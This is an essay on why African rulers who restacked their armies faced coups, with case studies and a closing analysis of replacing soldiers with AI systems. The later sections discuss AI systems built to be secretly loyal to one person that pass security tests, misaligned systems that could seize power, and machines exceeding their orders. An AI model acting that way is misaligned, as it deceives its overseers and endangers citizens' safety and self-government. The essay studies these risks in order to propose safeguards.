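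Violence between communities before independence is a reasonable measure of how bitter ethnic politics had become, but it covers only one kind of danger. The threats that worried Obote came later, from rivals inside the state, and Olympio's killers would not have shown up in such a measure either. In her book, Harkness also compares the rulers' policies with how far ethnicity had entered politics before independence and with which European power had governed the country. None of these measures shows what a ruler had heard about his own officers.

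The third reply, which Harkness takes from Sudduth, is that leaders at high risk of a coup often avoid purging. If early African rulers behaved this way, those who restacked their armies would tend to be the ones who felt relatively safe, and the figures would understate the danger of restacking. Some frightened rulers, such as Obote and Amin, went ahead anyway.

These replies make it hard to believe that prior danger explains everything, but they do not show how much it explains. Nor do they show how much is explained by older causes, such as the pre-colonial kingdoms that Paine emphasises, which could have led to both restacking and coups. Restacking an unmatched corps probably made coup attempts more likely, and 3.2 is probably a better estimate of the size of the effect than 6.5, though the true effect may well be smaller than either.

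### What dated purges would add

With yearly data, a researcher could compare a country with itself over time, which would hold constant features that do not change, such as an old kingdom or a colonial recruiting policy. If Harkness is right, coup attempts should cluster in the years when a ruler is replacing officers and become rarer once he has finished. If mismatch is the cause, the danger should be present before he replaces anyone. If rulers replace officers in response to plots, reports of plots should come before the changes in appointments.

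The first test probably contains enough coups to distinguish some of these patterns. Suppose restacking took five of the twenty years in each of the twelve countries. About 12 of the 47 attempts would fall in those years if attempts were spread evenly, and about 27 if the risk was four times as high during restacking.

Part of the necessary data already exists. *Purging militaries* (Sudduth 2020) introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges, covering 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. Research assistants read news reports and books on each country, and a second assistant checked every case. The dataset gives the month of all but 87 purges, along with the posts affected, the rough number of people removed, and whether the ruler dismissed them or had them arrested or killed.

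An older dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz is closer to Harkness's subject in one respect, because it records widespread forced retirement of officers from outside the ruler's ethnic or religious group. But as Sudduth points out, once a leader has done this, the dataset normally codes him the same way every year until he loses power. It can therefore show the year such a policy began, but little about what happened afterwards.

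Exact dates matter because purges also follow coups, which is the starting point of Goldring and Matthews's *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023). If a coup fails in February and the ruler dismisses fifty officers in March, yearly data show both events but not which came first. Sudduth also records the reasons for each purge, so a researcher can exclude purges that punished men for a plot.

In sub-Saharan Africa, an authoritarian government had about a 26 per cent chance of carrying out at least one purge in any given year, so roughly one coup in four would fall in a purge year even if purges and coups were unrelated. Most purges evidently provoke no coup, so it would be more informative to know which kinds do, for instance whether removing one general is safer than retiring forty captains.

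Sudduth's data begin in 1965, so they exclude Togo's first coup, and they do not include the ethnic group of the men removed. They also omit changes to an army's ethnic makeup made without dismissals, such as those under Nigeria's regional quota. To track such changes, researchers would need promotion lists and cadet intakes for each year, like those Luckham and Miners compiled for Nigeria.

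## Why some rulers remade their armies without a coup

The risk of a coup may depend less on whether a ruler replaces soldiers than on how he does it. In 1964 Tanganyika's government dismissed its army and built another, and no coup followed. In 1984 Cameroon's president ordered some of his palace guards to other posts, and the guard rebelled the next day. If expecting to lose their posts were enough to make officers rebel, Tanganyika would have faced a much greater risk than Cameroon.

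Under the model of an officer's choice, a ruler might avoid a coup by disarming his officers before they learn of the plan, bringing in foreign troops, or making removal less painful. He could also proceed so slowly that few serving officers expect to be removed.

### Tanganyika disarmed its soldiers first

Julius Nyerere, Tanganyika's president, went into hiding during the mutiny of January 1964 and had no force of his own that could stop it. On 25 January British marines landed at Colito barracks and disarmed the mutineers. Nyerere later remarked, "It is not easy to disarm an army", and apologised to the country for the episode.

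According to Zirker, the government then dismissed the entire army. This is a slight exaggeration, because the captain who rose to major-general that year must have served in the old army. In September, after Tanganyika had merged with Zanzibar to form Tanzania, the government set up the Tanzania People's Defence Force. All officers and men had to have been active members of one of the two ruling parties, and party commissars received military appointments. Strict quotas divided places among ethnic groups, and the government kept groups it thought prone to military adventures out of the senior ranks.

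The soldiers had already been disarmed when they learned that they would lose their jobs. Nigerian troops took over from the British in the spring and stayed until the new force was ready, so the dismissed men never had a chance to resist.

Uganda had the same opportunity, since British troops put down the mutiny there too, but Obote made few changes to his army. His son says he later meant to build a party army like Nyerere's. If so, he waited too long. By 1971 Amin's followers were armed, and no foreign troops were in Kampala to disarm them.

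Tanganyika's ethnic diversity made Nyerere's task easier. The country had more than 120 ethnic groups. The largest, the Sukuma, made up about 13 per cent of the population, and no other exceeded 5 per cent. Nyerere belonged to a very small one, the Zanaki, so he could not have filled an army with co-ethnics, and the men he dismissed had no large ethnic group behind them. Tanganyika is therefore good evidence that a government can replace an army safely, but little evidence about replacing one ethnic group in an army with another. Zirker writes that the new army still threatened to intervene in politics from time to time, as in 1982.

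### Three presidents change Kenya's officers

Kenyatta avoided a coup without disarming his army. According to Harkness, he recruited a new air force and paramilitary units from the Kikuyu to counterbalance the army, then rebuilt the army's officer corps almost entirely with Kikuyu. ADF agrees that he moved quickly but says he only partly succeeded, because the Kikuyu were just 21 per cent of the population.

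The careers of the top commanders fit ADF's version better. Joseph Ndolo, a Kamba, headed the armed forces until 1971, when he resigned after witnesses linked him to a coup plot. Jackson Mulinge, also a Kamba, was then the country's most senior soldier until 1986. Kenyatta's Kikuyu officers mostly rose to posts below theirs, so a Kamba major could still see Kamba generals above him.

Kenyatta also had many posts to fill without dismissing any Africans. At independence 85 of the army's 165 officers were British. Only seven of the African officers were Kikuyu, but giving Kikuyu half of the British posts would have raised their share of the officer corps to about 30 per cent, and giving them all of those posts would have raised it to more than half. A ruler who came to power ten years later, when Africans held all these posts, would have had to remove many of them to get the same result.

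Daniel arap Moi, who succeeded Kenyatta in 1978, inherited a full officer corps and began by purging the high command. The rebels who attempted a coup in August 1982 came mainly from the air force, which Kenyatta had built as a Kikuyu counterweight. Their leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was a Luo senior private whom a purge of generals did not threaten directly, although the air force's role makes the attempt look like a privileged group defending its position. Moi's purge may have angered Kikuyu officers enough for some to join, but that is weak evidence that it caused the attempt.

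After the 1982 coup attempt failed, Moi disbanded the air force and, according to ADF, removed most of the few Kikuyu who still held positions of authority. He faced no further attempt, although these changes to the armed forces were more drastic than his earlier ones. Mwai Kibaki, elected in 2002, replaced Moi's Kalenjin appointees with Kikuyu. According to Harkness's figures, Kibaki was in one of the most dangerous situations a new leader can face, because he had been elected to lead a country whose forces were stacked in favor of another group. Yet she counts the 1982 coup attempt as Kenya's only one. Coups had become rarer across the continent by 2002, which may have protected Kibaki more than anything he did.

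### A day's warning in Cameroon, and balance in Senegal

Paul Biya, a southerner, took over from Ahidjo in Cameroon in 1982 and inherited a Republican Guard in which northerners were strong. The two men soon quarrelled. Ahidjo went into exile in 1983, and early the next year a court sentenced him to death in his absence for plotting against Biya. On 5 April 1984 Biya ordered the transfer of northern guardsmen away from the palace. Guardsmen rebelled the next day, and loyal army units defeated them after several days of fighting in the capital.

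Biya's order had nearly every feature that makes a removal dangerous. It singled out men by region while they were armed and stationed next to the president. He offered them other posts rather than dismissing them, but their former patron was under a death sentence, so they had reason to doubt that Biya would stop at a transfer.

Biya may have ordered the transfers because he had heard of a plot. If so, the transfers did not create the danger, but they probably made the plotters act before they were ready, which could help explain why they lost. A sudden transfer may therefore provoke a coup attempt while making it less likely to succeed, which is a reasonable trade for a ruler who is sure the plot is real. Biya replaced the guard afterwards and was still president four decades later.

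Léopold Senghor, Senegal's president from 1960 to 1980, largely avoided the problem. He was a Serer and a Catholic in a mostly Muslim country whose largest group was the Wolof, so, like Kaunda in Zambia, he had few co-ethnics to stack an army with. He kept an ethnically mixed officer corps. In December 1962 he fell out with his prime minister, Mamadou Dia. Gendarmes obeyed Dia, while the army backed Senghor. Senghor replaced the army's chief of staff during the crisis but did not then purge officers by ethnic group. His supporters called Dia's actions a coup attempt, a description Dia always rejected.

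French troops stayed in Dakar throughout Senghor's presidency, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the mixed officer corps. Senghor also survived without rebuilding the army along ethnic lines, so his case can't show how a ruler could do that safely.

### Rulers purge when they feel safe

Comparing purges is also difficult because rulers choose when to carry them out. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, found that rulers do less to coup-proof their governments as the risk of a coup rises. Many scholars had assumed that frightened rulers purge most, often citing Saddam Hussein's Iraq as an example.

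Her dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013), written under the name Koga, contains an earlier version of the tests, covering 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. For an otherwise typical dictator, the chance of a military purge in a given year was about 5 per cent when his risk of losing office to a coup was average, at 4 per cent. When that risk was 10 per cent, the chance of a purge fell to about 4 per cent. The drop was in purges of generals and other senior officers, as purges of ordinary soldiers were about equally rare at every level of risk.

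Koga also tested whether rulers expand their paramilitary forces when they are in danger. Using data on 201 countries from 1968 to 2003, she estimated the risk of a coup attempt from income, type of government and the time since the last attempt. When the estimated risk rose from zero to 10 per cent, the paramilitaries' share of all ground forces in the following year fell from 37 per cent to 35.7. This one-year effect is small, but the share changes slowly, so in her model a risk that stayed high for many years would have several times that effect.

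Danger makes rulers cautious, and Koga's results on timing help explain when they stop being cautious. Dictators who had taken power in a coup were more likely than others to purge the army during roughly their first five years. She argues that a successful coup shows every officer that many of his colleagues support the new ruler, so few will join a plot against him. Dictators who came to power by other means purged least at the start and more as the years passed.

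A failed coup gives a ruler a similar opportunity. Failed coups raised the chance of a purge by about seven percentage points at first, and the effect lasted about eight years. In the first year, the plotters were the targets of 80 per cent of purges, so revenge explains much of the initial effect. Their share fell to 36 per cent in the second year and to zero from the third, so rulers were also using the opportunity to remove other officers. Moi's removal of Kikuyu after 1982 fits this pattern well.

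Purging at such a moment still carries some risk. Koga estimates that a dictator who had just survived a coup had a 5.3 per cent chance of facing another failed coup in the following year, compared with 2.1 per cent for one who had never faced a failed coup. The recent survivor's risk of a successful coup was somewhat lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Not every ruler who takes power in a coup has time to purge, and Ironsi, whom Nigeria's first coup brought to power, lasted only six months.

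If safe rulers carry out most purges, purges will look less dangerous than they are. Suppose 100 rulers are fairly safe and 100 are in danger. A purge doubles a safe ruler's chance of facing a coup attempt that year, from 5 to 10 per cent, and triples the chance for a ruler in danger, from 20 to 60 per cent. Half of the safe rulers purge, but only five of those in danger dare to. We would then expect eight attempts against the 55 rulers who purge and about 21.5 against the 145 who do not, which is a rate of about 15 per cent in both groups. A researcher who compared these rates would conclude that purges are harmless, even though every purge at least doubled the risk.

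The bias is probably much weaker in Koga's data than in this example, because purges were only slightly rarer among the dictators at higher risk. But her estimates of risk leave out what a ruler heard from his informers, and his private fears may have influenced him far more than the risks she measured. Some rulers also do the opposite and purge when they feel threatened. Obote demoted Amin after two attempts on his own life, and Biya may have moved against his guard because of a plot. Purges like these make replacement look more dangerous than it is. Nobody has established which of the two errors is larger for Africa after independence.

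### What a presidential guard changes

The usual alternative to purging an army is to build a second force. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) uses sixteen case studies and new data on security forces in many countries to show that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where a ruler counterbalances the army in this way. Her evidence suggests that this is because soldiers in a separate force, such as Nkrumah's guard in Ghana, have their own reasons to fight for the ruler, rather than because plotters struggle to coordinate with units outside the army's command.

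Yet that guard had also helped to provoke the coup, and De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, concludes that resentment of such forces within the regular army can provoke new coup attempts. Whether a guard makes a ruler safer depends on how much it increases coup attempts and how much it reduces their chance of success. If it cut the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent, the ruler would be safer as long as attempts increased by less than two thirds. If it was still too weak to affect the success rate, any increase in attempts would leave him worse off.

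Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews their results. Powell found fewer coup attempts and fewer successes where paramilitaries were large relative to the army, but found no effect from the number of separate forces. Böhmelt and Pilster found no link between counterbalancing and coup success, but found that attempts were rarest at moderate levels of counterbalancing. In a Peace Research Institute Oslo review of De Bruin's book, the reviewer is sceptical that counterbalancing prevents coups and asks how the book's results on coup success would change if counterbalancing were measured differently.

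Koga's results give reason for caution about Powell's finding on coup attempts. If rulers expand their paramilitaries mainly when they are safe, countries with large paramilitaries will have fewer attempts even if the paramilitaries deter nobody. De Bruin's main finding is less exposed to this problem because it concerns what happens once soldiers have decided to attempt a coup.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate. It starts from the idea that the success of coup-proofing depends on timing, and looks at the period after a failed coup, which Koga also identified as an opportunity for purges.

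### Niger in 2023

A guard can also turn on the ruler, as Biya's did. In Niger, the presidential guard defeated a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before President Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration. On 26 July 2023, the same guard, under General Abdourahmane Tchiani, took Bazoum prisoner. The army command declared its support for the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed.

Olayinka Ajala, a political scientist who interviewed people in Niger, told ADF that there were rumours of a military restructuring that would have removed Tchiani. He thinks this helped precipitate the coup. If he is right, the coup partly resembles Uganda's in 1971, when soldiers also acted on a rumour about one powerful man. An officer who commands the president's guard can act on such a rumour very quickly.

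Ethnicity may have contributed. Bazoum came from a small Arab group, the Ouled Slimane, that made up perhaps 0.5 per cent of the population, and opponents spread unfounded rumours that he was a foreigner. Tchiani is Hausa, like most of the army's leaders. Bazoum's predecessor, Mahamadou Issoufou, had tried to recruit more soldiers from minorities such as the Tuareg and introduced a quota. Ajala points out that officers take 20 to 30 years to become generals. Issoufou took office in 2011, so cadets who entered under his quota could hardly have become generals before the 2030s.

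The quota therefore did not immediately threaten Tchiani's post. Bazoum also could not have filled the army with his own people, because there were far too few of them. Tchiani seems to have reacted to the threat of his own removal, and a Hausa president who wanted to replace him as guard commander might have faced the same reaction. ADF itself says it is unknown how much ethnic grievances mattered.

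Tchiani said instead that the army had acted because of worsening security and bad government. Niger had been fighting jihadist groups for years, and soldiers in Mali and Burkina Faso had used similar arguments for their coups. Some officers may well have believed this, which could help to explain why the rest of the army accepted the coup. But the insurgency does not explain why the president's own guard moved that July, and a general about to lose his job would have had good reason to talk about security instead. The rumour fits the timing better, though Ajala learned of it from interviews and it is not clear whether Bazoum had made a decision.

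### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The table compares how the six rulers went about changing their forces, or were expected to.

| Ruler | Speed | Warning | Weapons | Foreign troops | Offer to displaced men | Coup attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyerere, 1964 | Months | None before disarmament | Taken first | British, then Nigerian | Little known | None |
| Kenyatta, 1963–78 | Years | Visible in promotions | Kept | British in 1964 | Top commands for some Kamba | None, but a plot in 1971 |
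| Moi, 1978–82 | Quick at the top | Visible in dismissals | Kept | None used | Little known | Failed |
| Senghor, 1960–80 | No ethnic replacement | None needed | Kept | French garrison | None needed | Disputed, 1962 |
| Biya, 1984 | Immediate | One day | Kept | None used | Other postings | Failed |
| Bazoum, 2023 | Not begun | Rumours | Kept | French and American, but they did not act | Unclear | Succeeded |

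Six cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The strongest statistical evidence, from Harkness's comparison of countries, supports leaving the inherited officers alone. There is also fairly good evidence that an established second force makes coups fail, but not that it deters attempts. Koga shows that rulers tend to wait until they are strong before purging. Waiting probably makes them safer, but her results on failed coups leave room for doubt.

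Disarming the old army first is in principle the most convincing safeguard against a coup, as in Tanganyika, but a ruler needs another force to do it. If he builds that force himself, the regular officers can watch it grow, as Nkrumah's did. Nyerere avoided this problem because the British arrived within days, before his soldiers could prepare.

Foreign troops defend a ruler only if their governments are willing to use them. About 1,500 French and 1,100 American soldiers were in Niger in July 2023, and none intervened to save Bazoum. West African governments threatened to send a force but never did. In December 2025, however, Nigerian aircraft and troops helped the government of neighbouring Benin defeat a coup attempt. An officer planning a coup has to guess whether foreign troops will intervene, so a garrison may deter him even if it would have stayed out of the fighting.

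The evidence does not clearly favour either gradual or rapid change. Gradual change worked for Kenyatta, who could fill posts vacated by British officers, but it gives opponents more time to organise, and a quota for cadets does not affect generals who are already able to carry out a coup. Rapid change gives opponents less time, but only if soldiers do not hear of it beforehand. Secrecy is also risky, because a ruler known to dismiss men without warning cannot reassure those who remain, and they may act on the next rumour even if it is false.

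Compensation is a plausible explanation but poorly tested. In the model, it can remove an officer's reason to attempt a coup, provided he believes the ruler will pay. Kenyatta's Kamba generals suggest that keeping a few prominent men in place might have some of the same effect at little cost. Giving more money to the whole army, however, may increase the risk. Sudduth's review cites studies in which higher military spending went with more successful coups, because soldiers with more resources are better able to carry one out. The promise of more money also gives officers something to lose, and they may try to overthrow a ruler they suspect, rightly or wrongly, of planning to cut it.

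## What the transition period implies for replacing soldiers with AI systems

No government has yet replaced its army with AI systems, so Africa's coups offer only an analogy. Writers on AI and coups mostly ask what a ruler could do once he no longer needed soldiers. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him, and then seize power without persuading anyone to help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise says that a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that would once have needed many conspirators.

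These works cover the transition period much less. This is the time between the first sign that a ruler will replace a force and the point when that force can no longer resist. Harkness's argument suggests that soldiers might attempt a coup in this period. But she was writing about African officers who feared ethnic exclusion, so extending her argument to automation is speculative.

### What armed forces had automated by late 2026

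"Military AI" covers very different things, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide into decision aids, weapons, operational support such as logistics, and office work. Armies have used computer systems to support decisions since the 1970s, and machine learning has mostly made these systems better at sifting data that human analysts used to read.

At a military exercise in Morocco in May 2026, American staff used Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, to make a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire, and dozens of people were still working in the operations centre. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told reporters that systems able to fire without human approval already exist, but he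 would not say whether anyone had used them in real operations.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. British officials were also considering whether to drop the rule that humans should always choose targets. Some of this autonomy arises because operators can't attend to every drone. The more drones one operator handles, the more often he has to leave a decision to the software on board, according to *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт.

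Human approval can also become cursory. According to Vision of Humanity, which publishes research by the Institute for Economics and Peace, Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight more formal than meaningful.

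Armies have also begun to reorganise around these systems. In autumn 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) presents as a response to slow weapons buying. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under the Pentagon's memorandum, the command will have its own personnel, budget, purchasing powers and career paths for officers and enlisted soldiers, and will support the existing regional commands. Congress has to legislate for it, and the Pentagon wants it in place by 1 October 2027. Ukraine and Russia had already set up drone services.

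In Webtekno's Turkish report *Eski CIA Başkanından Çarpıcı Öngörü*, the retired general David Petraeus expects that by 2030 AI networks could command sensors and weapons and coordinate groups of machines as large as a battalion. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says in the same report that humans will always make the final decision to fire. General Mark Milley, formerly the top American officer, predicted in 2024 that a third of the US military could be robotic by 2039, according to MOAA's *One third of military could be robotic by 2039*.

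None of these accounts describes an army in which AI has replaced the officers of even one battalion. If a transition period has begun anywhere, it is at an early stage.

### Soldiers who can see their replacement coming

If a ruler announces that autonomous units will do most of the army's work within ten years, his officers will still command troops and control armouries, but each delivery of machines will weaken them. If he promises them pensions or other jobs, they will have the same reason to doubt him as African officers had to doubt promises not to purge them. Their prospects may even be worse. John Bangura lost his post in Sierra Leone's army in 1967 and was commanding that army a year later, but an officer whose occupation has disappeared can't expect a new government to call him back.

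An army once threatened its government because the army was about to become unnecessary, according to the historian Bret Devereaux in *Collections* (2025). Near the end of the American War of Independence, officers feared that Congress would send them home without the pay and pensions it owed them. Someone circulated two anonymous letters in their camp. One called a meeting, against regulations, and the other threatened that the army would refuse to disband unless Congress met its demands. Politicians who wanted a stronger central government were encouraging the officers, and Devereaux thinks it is unclear whether any of them seriously considered a coup.

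George Washington persuaded the officers to back down, and Congress offered them five years' full pay in place of a pension for life. The money came in certificates that soon lost much of their value, so the officers had been right to worry. The episode shows that fear of redundancy can turn an army against its government without any ethnic quarrel, and that such a crisis can end without violence.

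The model of an officer's choice suggests when replacement would become dangerous. If a coup has a 40 per cent chance of success, an officer in the model attempts one when his risk of removal is above 40 per cent. Suppose a government has 100 officers and wants to replace half of them with machines. If it does so at once, each officer has a 50 per cent risk of removal, and a coup looks worthwhile. If it instead stops appointing officers and waits ten years, while one in twenty of those still serving leaves each year for ordinary reasons, about 60 will remain and it will have to dismiss only ten. An officer who hoped to stay would then have a risk of removal of about one in six, well below the threshold.

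However, this works only if the officers believe half of the posts will survive. If they expect automation to eliminate every post, the 60 who wanted to stay are certain to lose theirs, and spreading the process over ten years only delays the loss.

Replacing soldiers gradually should threaten fewer officers, but it gives those it does threaten more time to attempt a coup. In the model, even an officer who is sure to lose his post gives up on a coup once its chance of success falls below 25 per cent. If new machines reduce that chance by three percentage points a year, it takes five years to fall from 40 to 25 per cent. If all the machines arrive within one year, the danger ends within that year.

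A sudden replacement would also be hard to keep secret. A government that wants an autonomous army has to design, buy and test it, usually in front of the officers it will replace. Unless foreign troops disarm the old army first, as they did in Tanganyika, those officers are likely to have years of warning.

Partial automation might also make coups easier for some officers. An officer with human soldiers has to worry that they won't obey him, as Igbo officers found in Nigeria in July 1966. If machines replaced the soldiers first and accepted the remaining officers' orders, each officer would need fewer people to cooperate. In the model, raising the chance of success from 40 to just over 50 per cent is enough to make a coup attractive to an officer who isn't under threat. The most dangerous officers might then be those who run the new systems, since they have nothing to fear from automation.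 Similarly, in Niger, the commander of the presidential guard took prisoner the president he was supposed to protect.

### Why automation may not provoke soldiers

Automation would remove the ruler's co-ethnics along with everybody else, so no group would have the same reason to feel singled out as when it loses jobs to a rival ethnic group. But this could make the ruler less safe in one way, because he would have no favoured officers whose careers depended on his success. If he instead began with units led by officers from other groups, he would be using machines to shift the army's ethnic balance towards his own group, and Harkness's argument would apply almost unchanged.

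Governments can also pay soldiers to leave. The United States cut its active-duty forces from about 2.1 million people in 1989 to about 1.4 million ten years later, partly by paying those who left voluntarily, and nobody seriously expected a coup. This is good evidence that a professional army can accept large cuts, but little evidence about countries where coups are a realistic possibility. In Togo in 1963, jobless veterans overthrew Olympio even though nobody was changing the army's ethnic makeup.

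AI may also enter armies as equipment long before it replaces units, and more equipment seems to go with fewer coups. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and colleagues compared countries' armies between 1979 and 2019, measuring how many tanks and armoured vehicles they had relative to personnel. The university summary *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* (2022) reports that more mechanised armies posed a lower coup risk. The researchers suggest that good equipment keeps soldiers content. They also think that vehicles deter coups, because soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and a clash between armoured units in a city could be very destructive.

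It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI. Rulers may give tanks mainly to armies they already trust, in which case the tanks are not what keeps the rulers safe. In Uganda in 1971, armoured vehicles helped the coup plotters. Tanks also need crews, so mechanisation changes what soldiers do without making most of them unnecessary. The finding supports the idea that autonomous equipment need not alarm an army at first, but it can't show what happens once the equipment can operate without soldiers.

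Officers may never have a clear moment when they learn that they are redundant. Harkness's argument depends on officers noticing the threat, which was easy in Sierra Leone's tiny army. Armies are handing work to machines much less visibly, one task at a time. A major who uses software to rank targets may think of it as a tool for years, and by the time he realises it could replace him, he might be unable to resist. Some planners already think of robots as a way to save labour. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes an argument that America could bring troops home and rely more on unmanned weapons without weakening deterrence, and predicts that governments will need far fewer people for both work and war.

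The replacement may also never be complete. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the uncertainty of war has frustrated ambitious plans for automation since the Cold War. It predicts that armies that adopt AI will add procedures and administration around it, which would create new work for officers.

The analogy with African armies is probably closest for states where a coup has a fair chance of success and officers have few other ways to make a living. Those states have had the least money to build autonomous forces, though cheap drones may change that. In the rich countries that are building autonomous forces, a coup by redundant officers seems unlikely, and the greater danger may be a ruler who no longer needs his soldiers' consent.

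### What soldiers' refusal prevents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments have to keep the goodwill of their police, spies and soldiers. If a government harms them or the people they come from too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Automated forces would weaken this restraint. The paper adds that citizens have historically had revolution as a last resort, but that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on the government.

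Soldiers' choices have often decided such confrontations. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization* cites the Chinese army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protest movement and uses interviews in Egypt and Tunisia to examine why some armies protect a democratic transition and others end it. In Uganda in 1966, Obote could not have completed his self-coup if his soldiers had refused to attack the Kabaka's palace. In Sierra Leone the following year, Lansana tried to keep the elected opposition out of office, but other officers ended his attempt within two days. Those officers could have done much less if his force had consisted of obedient machines.

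Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, and each decides alone. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 100 machines run the same software and respond identically, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all refuse and a 98 per cent chance that none does. Real soldiers influence one another, and a single soldier's refusal would rarely stop a self-coup. But a ruler who expects some refusals has to worry that they will spread, or that someone will warn his opponents. He might be able to find out beforehand what the machines will do.

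American military law gives soldiers limited room to refuse orders. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains that the law presumes orders to be lawful, and that soldiers may consider only some of the legal limits on the government when they judge an order. Courts have rejected disobedience as a way to challenge orders that are not clearly unlawful. Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025) finds that the law is confused on cases where a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home in ways that could violate citizens' liberties.

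Some lawyers would not want soldiers to have much more freedom. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that making officers guardians of the constitution would undermine civilian control, because they could end up vetoing the policies of elected leaders. Even on this view, an order to launch a coup or to shoot unarmed, peaceful protesters would be illegal.

A ruler's uncertainty about what his soldiers will do may restrain him more than their legal rights do. That restraint has often failed. Amin's soldiers massacred hundreds of their own comrades, and many armies have fired on crowds. A machine that reliably rejected unlawful orders might protect citizens better than frightened conscripts do, since threats to family and offers of promotion would not influence it. Whether it rejected those orders would depend on the people who wrote its instructions and could change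 them.

### Who controls the machines, and whether they obey

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, but that commanders will want to replace people with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper.

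Someone at the company that supplies the software can still refuse. Several sources told CBS News that Maven's users in Morocco worked through Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had pushed for safeguards that would explicitly prevent the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and C4ISRNET reports that an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of it.

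The dispute shows that a supplier can try to limit what an army does with its product, but also that a government can punish the supplier and look for another. It isn't obvious that companies should have this power. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, so the objection to officers who veto government policy also applies to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests a further danger, that governments might come to depend on AI firms for critical operations and that the firms could gradually displace democratic institutions.

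Davidson and his co-authors describe a more deliberate version of this danger. The head of an AI project might build systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass their security tests, and later help him take power. A ruler who replaced his officers with AI systems because he doubted the officers' loyalty could not be sure of the systems' loyalty either. He would know even less about the systems than about the officers, whose colleagues he could at least question.

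AI systems could also fail a ruler without anyone planning it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says the systems used to advise commanders often make things up, become less accurate as conditions change, show misplaced confidence and are open to manipulation by an enemy. In 2026 a senior American special operations officer quoted by Semafor said troops had to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

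A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the seizure and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers had not intended, the seizure would have made it very easy for them to take power for themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how likely misalignment is. But it identifies a weakness in the idea that perfectly loyal machines would make a ruler safe, because the more completely he replaces his soldiers, the less he can do if the machines turn out not to be loyal.

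Outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure how often military AI systems exceed their orders. Wood and colleagues note that armies keep many details secret, and that criticisms of one kind of system may not apply to another. Even a low error rate would not show that the systems were safe. The plots against Amin reached only some of his units, but if all of a ruler's units ran the same software, one hidden fault could affect all of them at once.

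Existing rules barely address this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean a person approves every strike. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, says the legal limits on autonomous weapons and AI decision aids are still being developed. Most of the debate concerns whom such weapons may attack and who is responsible for mistakes. A coup or self-coup raises the separate problem of who may use them against the country's own government or citizens, and who could stop it.

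### Possible safeguards

Replacing soldiers in stages lets a government test the machines at each stage and stop if they behave badly, an option the African rulers did not have. The order probably matters too. Officers organised most of Africa's coups, so automating supply trucks should alarm an army much less than automating the command of units near the capital. A government worried about a self-coup might also want to automate those units last, since a ruler would need them to carry one out.

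Shared control aims to prevent any one person from commanding the whole force. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, and that auditors look for secret loyalties. Having several suppliers is similar to Kaunda's approach in Zambia, where army officers from different groups watched one another. It would also reduce the risk of a single fault spreading to every system. But Kaunda chose to keep that balance, and a ruler who controls the contracts can drop any supplier that gets in his way. A legislature or court that he cannot easily override therefore needs to protect shared control. In the United States, Congress can establish such protection when it legislates for the Autonomous Warfare Command, before most of the systems exist.

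*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes banning AI systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers, partly because they could suppress dissent. The ban would keep human officers in charge of human troops, but it would not stop machines from commanding other machines, which Petraeus expects to happen.

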